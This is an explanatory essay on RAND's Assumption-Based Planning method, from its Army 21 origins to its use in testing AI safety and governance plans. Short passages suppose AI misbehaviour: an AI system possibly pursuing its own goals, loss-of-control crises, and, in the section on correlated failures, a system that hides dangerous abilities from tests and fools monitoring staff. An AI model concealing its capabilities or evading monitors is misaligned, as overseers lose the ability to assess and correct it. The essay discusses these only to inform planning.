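# Assumption-Based Planning and its use in AI strategy

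## How the method works: the US Army's plan for the next century

Assumption-Based Planning (ABP) is a method for testing an existing plan by examining the assumptions it makes about the future. Planners list those assumptions, identify those that matter most and could plausibly fail, and decide what to watch for and what to do early. Researchers at RAND, an American nonprofit research institute, developed ABP for the US Army around 1990. Other armed services, companies, universities and public bodies have used it since, and people working on AI safety and governance have proposed using all or part of it for plans about advanced AI. An unrelated technique for automated planning in computer science has the same name.

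### Origins

James Dewar, a mathematician at RAND, and his colleague Morlie Levin began the work in 1987, and William Hix and Carl Builder soon joined them. Dewar recalls in his 2002 book on the method, *Assumption-Based Planning*, that the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989 greatly widened the Army's interest in planning for uncertain times. *Assumption-based planning for Army 21* (Dewar and Levin, 1992) describes the first application, and *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets out the general method.

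Army 21 was a planning exercise in which the Army's Training and Doctrine Command studied how the Army should expect to fight up to 30 years ahead. The command had been extrapolating current trends to a most likely future world, with a few variations, and planning for that. Dewar and his co-authors thought this was a sound way to plan when the most likely world has, say, at least an even chance of coming about. Thirty years out, the chance is far smaller, and a plan based on that world could be badly wrong. *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*, a later study for the Army by Dewar, Isaacson and Leed, said that even in 1987 such extrapolations seemed "of dubious merit" at that distance. Another RAND review, *Army 21 as the U.S. Army's Future Warfighting Concept* (Ben-Horin and Schwarz, 1988), called projections over 30 to 40 years "necessarily highly speculative" and recommended comparing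 several visions of the future.

Planners who distrust a single forecast often plan for the worst case, as the Army had done with a war in Central Europe. Dewar and colleagues objected that a worst case lumps all the dangers together, so when one recedes, planners can't tell which preparations to drop. ABP starts from the plan and ties each preparation to one assumption. In a review of RAND's work on uncertainty, Davis (2012) places ABP among several methods RAND developed as the Cold War waned, all of which made more allowance for surprises than traditional scenario-building.

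### The five steps

1. **Identify the load-bearing assumptions.** An assumption is an assertion about the future that underlies a plan, whether or not the planners have stated it. It is load-bearing if its failure would require significant changes to the plan.
2. **Identify the vulnerable ones.** An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could overturn it within the planning horizon, the furthest future date that the planning considers.
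3. **Define signposts.** A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in an assumption's vulnerability.
4. **Define shaping actions.** A shaping action is a step that the organisation takes now to control whether an assumption holds or fails.
5. **Define hedging actions.** A hedging action is a step that the organisation takes now to prepare for an assumption's failure.

The 1993 report uses "important" where Dewar's book uses "load-bearing". The later term is clearer because an assumption can concern something very important even if the plan doesn't depend on it. Signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions all depend on the list of vulnerable assumptions but not on one another, so once planners have the list, they can work on the three in any order.

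### Finding the assumptions

For Army 21, the RAND team needed a plan to test. Events in Eastern Europe and the Persian Gulf had made the existing field manual outdated, so the team chose the AirLand Battle-Future Umbrella Concept of September 1990, a draft concept for doctrine over the following 15 years. Its developers worked at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas and were available for interviews. They and the RAND team identified 23 assumptions, 15 explicit in the documents and eight implicit.

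Many of these assumptions bore little load. For example, the Army assumed it would fight alongside the forces of other nations and had spent a great deal of money and effort preparing to do so, but its operations would stay the same if it sometimes fought alone. The assumption that American long-range weapons would be militarily effective mattered more, because the whole concept was at risk if it proved false. Dewar and colleagues printed nine examples from the list and judged only the implicit ones arguably load-bearing.

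Nobody had written down the assumption about long-range weapons, so the team had to argue that it existed. They pointed to the places where the concept relied on the weapons working, showed how it would suffer if the weapons failed, and noted that the documents did not discuss what to do in that event. More generally, they advised looking for statements that reflect a choice, such as "We will stress offensive operations", because one can then ask what feature of the world would make offence the right thing to stress. A promise to produce the highest quality soldiers is a poor candidate, because it is hard to imagine an army setting out to produce bad ones.

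The search for assumptions became more systematic in the mid-1990s, when the Army asked RAND to test a newer concept, Force XXI. Dewar and colleagues separated the Force XXI documents into assertions about the world and actions the Army meant to take, then tried to link each assertion to an action with the word "therefore". Where no assertion justified an action, they inferred an unstated assumption. For instance, the Army planned better measures against friendly fire but gave no reason. The team supposed that the planners expected more trouble telling friend from foe on emptier battlefields, and less public tolerance of casualties. The team identified 51 explicit assumptions and 21 implicit ones, and checked the implicit ones with the people who had written the concept.

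### Finding which assumptions could fail

To learn which Army 21 assumptions were vulnerable, the RAND team gathered a broad set of changes that could plausibly happen in 25 to 30 years, without trying to predict which would. They used a Delphi survey, a technique invented at RAND for collecting expert opinion over several rounds without letting one dominant member sway the group.

The participants had to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years and knew only that no major nuclear war had taken place. They had to guess the Army's roles, missions and way of fighting. Before answering, each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world, none of which could depend on the answer to another. The team was interested in the questions themselves. An expert who asks whether the United Nations now has an effective military force evidently thinks that it might, and that this would matter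 to the Army.

In the first round, the participants wrote their questions independently. In the second, they saw everyone's questions and chose ten again. In the third, they ranked their own ten and explained how each related to the Army's way of fighting. Fourteen of the 16 participants finished. The team then matched the questions with assumptions that a "yes" or "no" answer would overturn, and carried four pairs forward.

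| Assumption | What the experts asked about the world in 30 years |
|---|---|
| The Army will continue to play a primary role in maintaining global stability | Is the United States still the world's policeman? Can the United Nations enforce its own sanctions by military means? |
| The United States will have at least rough parity in surveillance, long-range weapons and mobility | Does any nation have a force that threatens the United States? Is there a rival military superpower? |
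| The new concept will cover most of what the Army does | Did the Army take on more domestic missions? Are there severe threats to the global environment? |
| American long-range weapons will be militarily effective | Have there been breakthroughs in weapons, propulsion or transport? Do projectile weapons still dominate the battlefield? |

All the participants in this part of the exercise worked at RAND, although almost half were serving officers on a fellowship there. The people who had run the survey and those who had drawn up the assumptions did the matching through discussion, and Dewar and colleagues admitted that they had no systematic procedure for it. A different group might well have arrived at a different set of four.

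### Signposts

The Army's training command then held a three-day workshop where participants developed four hypothetical worlds. In each world, one assumption had failed, because planners using ABP consider failures one at a time. A world needs only enough detail to make the failure vivid and show how it could develop from the present.

In one of them, other countries had acquired the means to defeat precision guidance and stealth, the technologies behind the American lead in long-range weapons. Its signposts were easy to identify: demonstrations of such countermeasures, their fielding and their spread between countries. Planners could roughly estimate how quickly the assumption would weaken from the usual time between demonstrating a system and fielding it. Another signpost was a war in which the weapons plainly did not work. This could come as a complete surprise, as anti-tank weapons did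 in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, so the authors recommended some hedging immediately.

The world in which the Army had lost its primary role in global stability was much harder to see coming. Suppose the United Nations steps in to settle a conflict instead of the United States. Nobody has a motive to fake such an event, but a single case proves little, and even three out of the next four conflicts would leave room for doubt. UN troops had recently deployed in Croatia, which might have counted as a sign, but the study treated the war there as an internal struggle. The workshop also considered domestic indicators, such as a seriously worsening economy and violent unrest. Despite a concerted effort, the participants could find no single event that would clearly signal this world's arrival. In such a case, planners have to collect instances for and against and judge when the evidence for it outweighs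 the evidence against.

Political assumptions do sometimes have clear signposts. Dewar and colleagues retell a case from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering a very expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic. The investment made sense only if gas prices stayed high, but prices might fall if relations with the Soviet Union improved and Europe dropped its informal limit on Soviet gas. Shell's planners therefore identified the politicians and economists most likely to open up the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev was on their list, and in 1985 he brought one of the listed economists to Moscow as his chief economic adviser.

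### Shaping and hedging

The main shaping action for long-range weapons was to concentrate research and development on keeping them effective. This meant spending enough on countermeasures to precision guidance and stealth, and on ways to defeat those countermeasures. The authors conceded that the advice might look obvious, but they thought ABP had added the link to doctrine. Anyone tempted to cut that research could now see that the Army's whole way of fighting depended on it.

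Shaping was harder in the global-stability case because the Army controls little of what would determine whether it came about. The participants also concluded that this world was preferable to the present one, so they listed shaping actions that would help bring it about. The definition of shaping allows for cases where an organisation finds that it would prefer an assumption to fail.

Hedging and shaping require different kinds of thinking. Dewar's book gives the example of someone with an unreliable car who has planned a dinner at a restaurant. Taking the car in for repair is a shaping action, and the owner need only know that a breakdown would be unwelcome to think of it. Asking a neighbour in advance about borrowing their car is a hedging action, and it comes from imagining the evening with the owner's car already broken down. Hedging therefore requires replanning. The planners treat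 a possible failure as certain, work out how the organisation would respond, and then choose which parts of that response it should begin today. Shaping requires no replanning, because it aims to keep the present plan sound or to nudge events in a direction that the planners already prefer.

Replanning can go as far as redesigning the Army, as it did for the global-stability world. In that world, American dominance had slowly faded under budget pressure and industrial decline, and the United Nations called on the US Navy and Air Force but used regional armies for land operations. The participants divided the Army into three parts. A small combat force of three to five divisions would project power abroad, a large body of reservists would do domestic assistance and training, and a portion of the active-duty force would train and maintain the National Guard and Reserves. The participants worked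 out how officers would rotate among the parts, and only then asked which steps made sense in the present.

Hedging is therefore the most laborious part of ABP. Dewar and colleagues accepted that an organisation short of time might skip it in a planning cycle, at greater risk. They also warned that a hedge can undermine a shaping action. For example, someone who meets a wild animal should stand still and look fierce to deter an attack, because backing away to gain a head start may provoke one. Planners must therefore keep some hedges secret or delay them until shaping has visibly begun to fail.

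### When to act, and how far ahead to look

No organisation can afford every action that its planners think of. To decide which ones need attention now, the planners estimate how soon the assumption could fail, how well they could foresee the failure and how long the action would take to have its effect. They then apply the warning-time test to each shaping or hedging action:

1. Will there be warning that the assumption is failing? If so, go to question 2. If not, go to question 3.
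2. Will the warning come early enough to complete the action in time? If so, the action can wait for the signpost. If not, consider it for immediate implementation.
3. Could the organisation complete the action quickly enough to be of use after the assumption has failed? If so, the action can wait. If not, consider it for immediate implementation.

The result is a shortlist from which the organisation's leaders choose. It includes research on long-range weapons because, although enemy countermeasures would give some warning, the authors thought it generally too late to start work on defeating them once the first had appeared. The global-stability case is harder to settle. Where no clear signpost exists, planners cannot count on warning, so the test favours acting now on anything slow. But the authors also observed that very disruptive hedges, such as reorganising an army, may need clear evidence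 of failure before anyone can carry them out. They left the choice between acting early and waiting for that evidence to judgment.

If planners can estimate when an assumption will fail, they can also set a deadline for acting. The deadline is the latest date the organisation could start and still finish in time, and it starts then even if no signpost has appeared. An Army planner in the early 1990s who expected an assumption to fail in 2000 and needed five years to prepare should have budgeted the money for 1995.

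The same arithmetic limits how far ahead to plan. If an assumption is safe for 25 years and preparing for its failure takes eight, work doesn't need to begin for another 17 years, so the assumption lies outside the horizon. If another assumption is safe for 20 years but preparation also takes 20, work must begin today, and the horizon has to reach 20 years. In general, the horizon needs to reach only as far as the longest preparation that must start today. This is somewhat circular, because planners need a horizon before they can tell which assumptions are vulnerable. The 1993 report's solution is for leaders to set a tentative horizon and for planners to recommend lengthening or shortening it as they learn more.

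### The kind of plan it needs

ABP does not produce a plan, and it works poorly on a plan that avoids hard choices. The RAND team learned this from the Army Modernization Memorandum, the training command's strategy for new equipment. An early version was a ranked list of everything the Army would want if money were unlimited. The team learned very little from applying ABP to it, because the list provided reasonably well for almost anything that could happen, so its assumptions were broad and general. Even the ranking had no effect, since with unlimited money the Army could buy everything. After the Army fitted the list to a budget and its overseers adjusted it, the list reflected a much narrower view of what the future would require, which could turn out to be wrong.

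In the Force XXI study, Dewar and colleagues justified this by arguing that people truly reveal their assumptions only when they decide what to do. Planners may write that Russia could again become a superpower, for example, but the sentence does not show how seriously they take the possibility. If they then do nothing about it, they are assuming that it is remote, whereas if they pay to keep heavy forces and nuclear weapons in readiness and troops in Europe, they are assuming that it is likely enough to prepare for.

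ABP is most useful to those at the top of an organisation who look furthest ahead, but their plans tend to be the least detailed. The 1993 report acknowledges this tension. It says a plan is ready for ABP when it is close to implementation and reflects the resource limits that apply at its level, regardless of how detailed it is.

### Evidence that it works

Dewar concedes that it is difficult to count the surprises a method has prevented, and he offers two cases as indirect evidence. The military case involves the assumption about long-range weapons, which he describes as the assumption that the United States would keep its lead in them. He dates the discovery to 1987, three years before the draft concept that the 1993 report analyses, so he may mean an earlier version of the doctrine. According to Dewar, the finding led the Army to change the proposed doctrine to explicitly address the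 importance of keeping the lead. The assumption has since become more secure, so no failure has tested the change.

In the business case, from late 2000, Dewar's team told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans appeared to assume indefinite economic growth. He seemed taken aback but agreed it would be prudent to think through a couple of downturns. The market fell before the company had fully done so. By Dewar's account, the company was only partly prepared, though not entirely surprised, so the case provides little evidence about whether ABP improves results.

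Both stories come from the method's developer, but they do support the modest claim that outsiders with a systematic procedure can find load-bearing assumptions that capable planners have overlooked. Dewar reports that a typical application turns up at least one or two. The stories don't show whether the plans then fare better. In the 1993 report, Dewar and colleagues wrote that nothing done in the short term could prove that a planning method works, and that following one plan over the years couldn't either "unless there is a competing parallel plan". They proposed asking instead whether planners find the method useful, and counted ABP a success because the Army's doctrine and personnel planners had taken it up. In a later RAND study, *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies*, Aaron, Trujillo and colleagues (2008) used two sets of workshops to see whether ABP could help groups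 who disagreed sharply over counterterrorism to debate their options more systematically. The quality of planners' debate is easier to study than how their plans would have turned out without the method.

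## Proposals to test the assumptions behind AI safety and governance plans

In September 2020, the Effective Altruism Forum user weeatquince recommended ABP by name to people trying to improve the long-term future, including those worried about advanced AI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. The post, *How to think about an uncertain future*, argues that the movement relies too heavily on expected value calculations, which multiply the estimated probability of each possible outcome by its estimated value and add up the results. Weeatquince thought this method works well for comparing health charities backed by good evidence, but poorly when the probabilities are little more than guesses.

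ABP was one of several alternatives the author borrowed from RAND, the military and industry. Two others were exploratory modelling, which uses a computer model to show how different assumptions lead to different consequences, and scenario planning, which looks for a plan that would work in several possible futures. The author also urged people to "prepare and adapt" by watching for signs that a plan should change and by regularly reviewing their assumptions. For example, some people had seemed surprised that the arguments in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* did not fit the machine-learning systems that existed five years later.

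### Is it just critical thinking?

The post's one-sentence description of ABP covers load-bearing assumptions and vulnerability but leaves out signposts, shaping and hedging. In the comments on *How to think about an uncertain future*, Michael Wiebe asked how ABP, exploratory modelling and scenario planning differed, but nobody replied. His first impression was that they "just boil down to 'use critical thinking'".

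Wiebe's objection is fair to the description he had read, since telling planners to find their assumptions and ask whether they might fail adds little to telling them to think carefully. But the full method requires planners to produce something specific at each step, from a list of load-bearing assumptions to a set of actions sorted into those to consider now and those that can wait. Dewar and colleagues also ask planners to identify who should watch for each signpost, because the right observer often works in another organisation, such as an intelligence agency. Each action is tied to a particular assumption, so when that assumption becomes more or less likely to hold, planners know which actions to reconsider.

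Under Assumption-Based Planning, a research group that had based its programme on *Superintelligence* would have had to write down how it expected people to build advanced AI, name a development that would show this expectation was wrong, and decide what to do if that happened. An outsider could check whether the group had taken these steps much more easily than whether it had thought critically.

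ABP makes planners' critical thinking easier to inspect, but it can't replace that thinking or guarantee a good list of assumptions. Dewar and colleagues accepted that when the future is very uncertain, the result depends on how perceptive and careful the planners are.

Another commenter on *How to think about an uncertain future* asked in 2021 for evidence that the US military was good at managing risk. The author admitted having "zero empirical historical evidence" that the tools had worked for the military, but still found the theoretical case strong and had been impressed by people who used such methods. The author called all this "pretty weak evidence".

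The post also exaggerates the difference between ABP and forecasting by saying that none of the recommended tools involves predicting probabilities. Dewar and colleagues told planners with too many vulnerable assumptions to drop the least risky, where risk is roughly an assumption's importance multiplied by its probability of failing within the planning horizon. Planners can therefore use a rough forecast to choose which assumptions to focus on. This helps answer Stephen Clare, who pointed out in the comments that forecasters in Philip Tetlock's research had outperformed American military and intelligence analysts. Planners can use good forecasts within ABP without making the plan depend on them.

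No published AI plan appears to carry out all five steps of ABP. Three recent proposals for AI policy and safety share parts of the method, although none cites it.

### Writing out what happens next

The AI Futures Project is a research group known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published in October 2025, proposes a way to test policies for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Anyone proposing a policy writes a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each point, the writer asks what happens next and whether everyone involved is doing what best serves their own interests. If a country in the story would gain by breaking an agreement, for instance, the writer has to explain why it doesn't.

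The group found a hidden assumption in its own work this way while writing a scenario in which the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before either had built a superhuman programmer. A robust agreement would need technology to verify that both sides were complying, and much of it did not exist. The writers added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and they also changed their current policy priorities. In ABP's terms, they had discovered an implicit load-bearing assumption, that the means of verification would exist in time, and added a shaping action to make it true.

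Other policies fare worse. Governments have often responded to automation by retraining workers, which assumes that people can move into jobs that machines cannot do, but AGI might take those jobs too. The AI Futures Project also considers laws that make AI developers pay for the harm they cause. In its example, an American company must choose between using an AI system that might be pursuing its own goals and letting a Chinese rival, now two months behind, overtake it. Liability might have stopped some risky public releases earlier, but it doesn't help with this choice. The group accepts that such a law could still be worth having as part of a larger package.

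The Army workshop built its hypothetical worlds by starting with a failed assumption and working out what the Army should do. Scenario scrutiny instead starts with a policy that is supposed to succeed, and its assumptions show up where the scenario becomes hard to believe. This makes it a promising way to find implicit assumptions, which planners using ABP otherwise have to infer from documents and interviews.

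The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a scenario does not show which of its details are load-bearing, and that writing one can make its author too confident in a single future. It recommends asking "what if?" questions, such as what would happen if a company's chief executive secretly wanted to be a dictator, and favouring policies that would work in many possible futures. For each question, planners using ABP would also look for signs that the feared development was under way and choose early steps to prepare for it.

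One reader objected to the test of self-interest, arguing that leaders often act from ego or whim, and gave American tariffs as an example. But the post allows for people who act against their own interests, as long as the writer gives a reason. The group has since published the plan it was preparing, *AI 2040*, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040.

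### Working out what governments would need

Scenario scrutiny needs a policy to test, and governments may not have one for an AI crisis. They usually prepare by ranking risks by likelihood and impact and concentrating on those at the top. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can fail. Influenza headed the British government's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, such as COVID-19. In ABP's terms, the plan had a load-bearing assumption about how the disease would spread.

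Their alternative is to imagine a wide range of crises and ask what a government would need to be able to do in each. They assembled 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. In an earlier American exercise, 12 of the 15 scenarios were about terrorism. To avoid a similar imbalance, the team chose three two-way distinctions for each class in advance, such as whether anyone intended the outcome, and looked for scenarios across all the combinations.

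The team then listed 65 capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as containing a deployed AI system. For a given capability and scenario, the raters answered three yes-or-no questions:

- Does the capability meet a need that arises in the scenario?
- Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
- Would the response fail without it, because nothing could take its place?

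They also rated each capability's effectiveness and harmful side effects on three-point scales. From these ratings, the team could rank the capabilities under different rules a government might adopt. One rule favours capabilities that would help in many scenarios without doing serious harm. Another counts only those that would change the course of a crisis, and a third counts only those needed in the worst cases.

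Mengesha and colleagues found that most of the rules ranked the capabilities in nearly the same order. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under almost all of them. If a larger study confirmed this, a government could start building those capabilities before deciding how much risk to accept. The exception was the rule that counted only decisive capabilities, under which containing a deployed system ranked first. It was decisive in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions was decisive in just 4%.

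This is an early trial. The team did the rating itself and covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice. The rules may also agree partly because four of the five count any capability with at least a moderate effect. The fifth rule required a larger effect and produced a different order.

The results on preparation are more useful for ABP. The team judged that 12 of the 13 capabilities would generally need work before the crisis began. Under the warning-time test, a government should consider starting on these now unless it expects a warning early enough to build them. Some loss-of-control scenarios also required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitutes, so having most of them might help a government no more than having none.

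Mengesha and colleagues call a capability "load-bearing" if it helps and has no substitute. ABP uses the word for assumptions, but the two uses are connected, because a response plan that depends on an irreplaceable capability also assumes that the government will have it when the crisis comes. A planner using ABP would then ask what could prevent this and what to watch for. Mengesha and colleagues leave such questions open. They want governments to revisit the scenarios at agreed signposts, but they deliberately set no triggers for investing in a particular capability.

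### When more than one assumption fails

A plan that needs 12 things to go right is fragile even if each is likely. Dickens (2026) argues in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* that AI safety plans generally have this weakness. He calls such plans "depth-first" because they proceed through a series of steps that each depend on some condition. He counts at least eight conditions in Google DeepMind's safety plan and argues that the plan would fail if any one of them did not hold.

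A "breadth-first" plan has several routes to success that depend on different things. If one action needs only condition A, another needs only B, and a third needs only C, the plan can survive the failure of any two conditions. Dickens wants AI companies to publish what they will do if a step in their main plan fails. He also wants governments to require plans for a range of futures, including different speeds of AI progress. The broadest published plan he knows of is Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which considers four futures and how each could turn out well.

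The additional routes resemble ABP's hedging actions, but Dickens does not explain how a company would recognise that a condition had failed. His planners also pursue all the routes. An organisation without the resources to do this would need something like the warning-time test to decide which parts could wait.

The arithmetic supports his concern about long chains. If a plan needs ten independent conditions, each with a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Each condition could therefore look reassuring on its own even though the plan will probably fail.

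ABP examines a plan's assumptions one by one. If there are M ways for the assumptions to fail, there are 2^M − 1 possible combinations of failures, but Dewar and colleagues tell planners to consider only the M single failures. With ten conditions that can each fail in one way, this reduces the number of cases from 1,023 to ten. In the example above, however, there is about a 39% chance that exactly one condition fails and a 26% chance that two or more do. Planners who followed the rule would have no joint response ready if two or more failed.

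These figures assume that the failures are independent. Suppose instead that one event, with a 10% chance of happening, would overturn every condition, and that nothing else would overturn any of them. Each condition still has a 90% chance of holding, but the plans' prospects change:

| Plan | Chance of success if failures are independent | Chance of success if all conditions fail together |
|---|---|---|
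| One route that needs ten conditions | 35% | 90% |
| Three routes that each need one condition | 99.9% | 90% |

The long chain is more likely to succeed than before because the failures all occur in the same futures. The three routes lose almost all the benefit of having alternatives. Dickens recognises in a footnote that the number of conditions matters less than the probability that they all hold. Most real plans will lie somewhere between the two columns, and some of the conditions he lists are plainly related. For example, a sudden jump in AI capability could mean both that progress was not predictable and that there was no time to develop safeguards.

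A hedge can also fail for the same reason as the assumption it backs up. Suppose a company relies on tests to detect dangerous abilities in its AI systems, and has staff monitor the systems' behavior as a hedge in case the tests fail. A system that could hide its abilities in a test might also fool the staff. Planners who considered only the failure of the tests could easily assume that the monitoring would still work.

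Researchers who build scenarios for AI have the same difficulty. According to Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, Hua and Belfield's study of European competition law examined its variables mostly one at a time because their possible values made 486 combinations. This approach can miss cases where the value of one thing depends on another. For instance, someone might prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five, but prefer it sooner if it turned out to be easy to make safe. Another study, by Kilian and colleagues, used a computer and a survey of experts to reduce more than 15 million combinations to four scenarios. Those scenarios are only as good a guide to the future as the experts' forecasts.

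Dewar and colleagues knew that failures could reinforce one another. They defended their rule by arguing that nobody could examine every combination of failures in advance and that trying to would paralyse the analysis. They noted that business planners found more than six alternative worlds unwieldy. They made an exception for any combination that could be clearly shown to need special attention, but gave no procedure for finding one.

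Their discussion of signposts suggests a way to do it. In 1985, signs that the Soviet Union was about to break up would have weakened American assumptions about nuclear deterrence, military basing, the containment of communism and the future of NATO. In ABP's second step, planners already pair each vulnerable assumption with events that could overturn it, so they could also sort the list by event. Any event that threatens several assumptions would be worth treating as a single case, with its own hypothetical world and hedges that do not depend on anything the event would destroy.

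## RAND's work on artificial general intelligence: forecasts, triggers and hedges

The early arrival of AGI could overturn many assumptions at once. A government's plans for education, employment and cyber defence may all depend on AGI being decades away, whether or not anyone has written this down. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) considers how to plan for AGI without knowing when it will arrive.

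### From forecasts to plans

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved much earlier but still vary widely. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. For the full automation of labour, their median date was 2116. By early 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected AGI in about 2033, on a less demanding definition, and some heads of AI companies expected it within one to four years.

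Sarma and colleagues recommend using such forecasts to choose which futures to prepare for, without settling on one date. American defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan before agreeing on how likely it is, because such a war is plausible, would have serious consequences and would be hard to handle unprepared. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat early AGI the same way.

Sarma and colleagues list some policies that are useful whenever AGI arrives, including technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, the tracking of AI progress and forums for international coordination. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, similarly recommend beginning with "no-regret" steps. Other policies make sense only on a particular timeline, which in ABP's terms means they have a load-bearing assumption about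 timing. Strict safety requirements in the near term depend on AGI being close, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs depends on it being further off. Sarma and colleagues want policymakers to state these assumptions openly and reconsider them as evidence arrives.

Even the policies meant to work on any AGI timeline have load-bearing assumptions. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations may not be ready if AGI comes within a few years. Evaluation before release also depends on AI companies giving evaluators access to their systems. The list of policies will not be the resource-constrained plan that ABP needs until someone decides what to fund first.

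Policies that depend on a timeline are harder to choose. One argument for assuming a short timeline is that a government that prepares too early still gains useful staff and institutions, while one that prepares too late may face dangerous systems without safeguards. Sarma and colleagues reply that acting early also has downsides, though they are harder to see. Regulation can burden small companies more than large ones and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. Taken to extremes, the argument for assuming a short timeline could justify almost any spending, because its supporters can always point to a possible catastrophe.

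Sarma and colleagues propose matching each policy to the evidence that matters for it. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can do, even before release, because a system that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Help for workers can respond to measurable effects on jobs and wages. But governments need years to set up the unemployment insurance and retraining programmes for this, so Sarma and colleagues want them to start before those effects appear. The warning-time test leads to the same conclusion, since signs of mass unemployment would come too late for a government that still had to pass the legislation.

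### Triggers and trip wires

Sarma and colleagues also want planners to choose triggers for reconsidering their timelines. They give two examples:

- AI systems can autonomously complete software engineering projects that last several weeks.
- AI systems have substantially automated more than 50% of AI research.

If either happened, the assumptions behind longer timelines would need revision. These triggers closely resemble ABP's signposts, but Sarma and colleagues do not present them as an application of the method. In a later chapter, they mention assumption-based planning in passing as an approach that could supplement existing ways of forecasting AI, citing a 2023 article by Kyle Kilian and colleagues rather than Dewar's work.

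Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators of AI progress as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional examinations and mastered tests designed to remain difficult for years, yet no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when AI crosses them, and the right response depends on unforeseen circumstances. Sarma and colleagues therefore prefer to use indicators to organise regular assessments, without committing anyone to a particular response.

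ABP also leaves the decision to people. When planners see a signpost, they judge how much more vulnerable the assumption has become. By then they have already worked out what they would do if the assumption failed, and have started any preparations that take a long time. Sarma and colleagues recommend contingency plans for early AGI, but they don't connect their two triggers to particular plans. A government could agree that a trigger had been met and that long timelines now looked doubtful, and still have no response ready.

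Policy may not have changed after past milestones because nobody had agreed beforehand what a milestone would mean, which would support the opposite conclusion. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes specifying thresholds at which automated AI research would pose severe risks, and giving companies incentives to respond if AI passes one. This would make a threshold harder to explain away, but a badly chosen one could force a costly response to a false alarm. Governments can avoid both problems by preparing a response and deciding later whether to use it. RAND's later "Freedom of Action" strategy includes "break-glass plans" for AI crises, according to the AI research newsletter *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026).

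### Has AI met the triggers?

The first trigger concerns "multiweek" software projects, a wording that is open to dispute. Suppose one researcher directs dozens of AI agents, and in 11 days they write a computer-checked mathematical proof that would have taken people years. The project falls short of the trigger if "multiweek" refers to how long the AI works, but easily qualifies if it refers to how long people would need. The proof consists of code, but a computer can check every step, which is impossible for most software projects. The researcher's role also makes it unclear whether the agents worked autonomously.

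METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a more exact measure. It estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a system has a 50% chance of completing. Sarma and colleagues cite its December 2025 estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and a trend of doubling about every seven months. A two-week project takes a person about 80 hours, so AI would need four more doublings to reach that length, which the trend puts at about April 2028. With this measure, planners could agree on whether AI had met the trigger and would have a rough date to compare with the time their preparations needed. They could bring that date forward if progress sped up.

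The second trigger is no clearer. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues judged that people still directed research strategy and came up with new hypotheses, although AI tools reportedly made programming and machine-learning research much more productive. This does not establish how much of the research AI had automated. If a scientist chose a question and left AI to run the experiments and write up the results, people could disagree about whether AI had substantially automated the work. Sarma and colleagues' own report is hard to classify, because language models wrote most of its text while the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

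The percentage also depends on what one counts. If AI wrote most of a company's code, but most changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, the company would have passed 50% by share of code written but not by share of changes made without human help. The trigger does not specify whether one company is enough or the whole field has to pass the threshold.

Whether automation speeds up progress matters more for timelines. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 model by Tom Davidson in which even partial automation speeds up later progress, because better AI does more of the next round of research. Under a wide range of assumptions, going from AI that slightly speeds up research to AI that can fully replace human researchers might take a few years, not decades. Planners who waited for 50% could therefore learn of the acceleration too late.

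Sarma and colleagues collected mixed evidence on this. Experts at a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology broadly agreed that leading AI companies were already using their own systems to speed up research, but disagreed sharply about how far automation could go. In February 2026, the AI company OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model to be "instrumental in creating itself", but that description does not show how much time the model saved. In a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025, experienced software developers were 19% slower with AI tools, possibly because they were still learning to use them. The trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to later systems.

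AI companies are best placed to measure how far they have automated their research, but competition discourages them from sharing the results. Anyone monitoring this automation as an ABP signpost therefore needs access to the companies' records. Sarma and colleagues recommend standard measures that companies could later report securely to regulators.

Some companies have set their own thresholds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, calls for stronger safety measures once a model can do AI research and development autonomously. Unlike RAND's two triggers, this threshold is tied to a response.

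The wording of RAND's triggers makes it hard to tell whether AI has met them, but the shift in forecasts already justifies reconsidering the assumption that AGI is decades away. Reconsidering it takes little effort, but before taking a more disruptive step, a government would want a more exact trigger that named the companies, the measure of automation and the person responsible for checking it.

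### The first-mover assumption

People who argue for racing to build AGI often assume that the first country to succeed will gain a lasting advantage over its rivals. RAND's Jim Mitre told a Senate committee in March 2025 that AGI might give the first mover a significant advantage through the sudden emergence of a "decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025).

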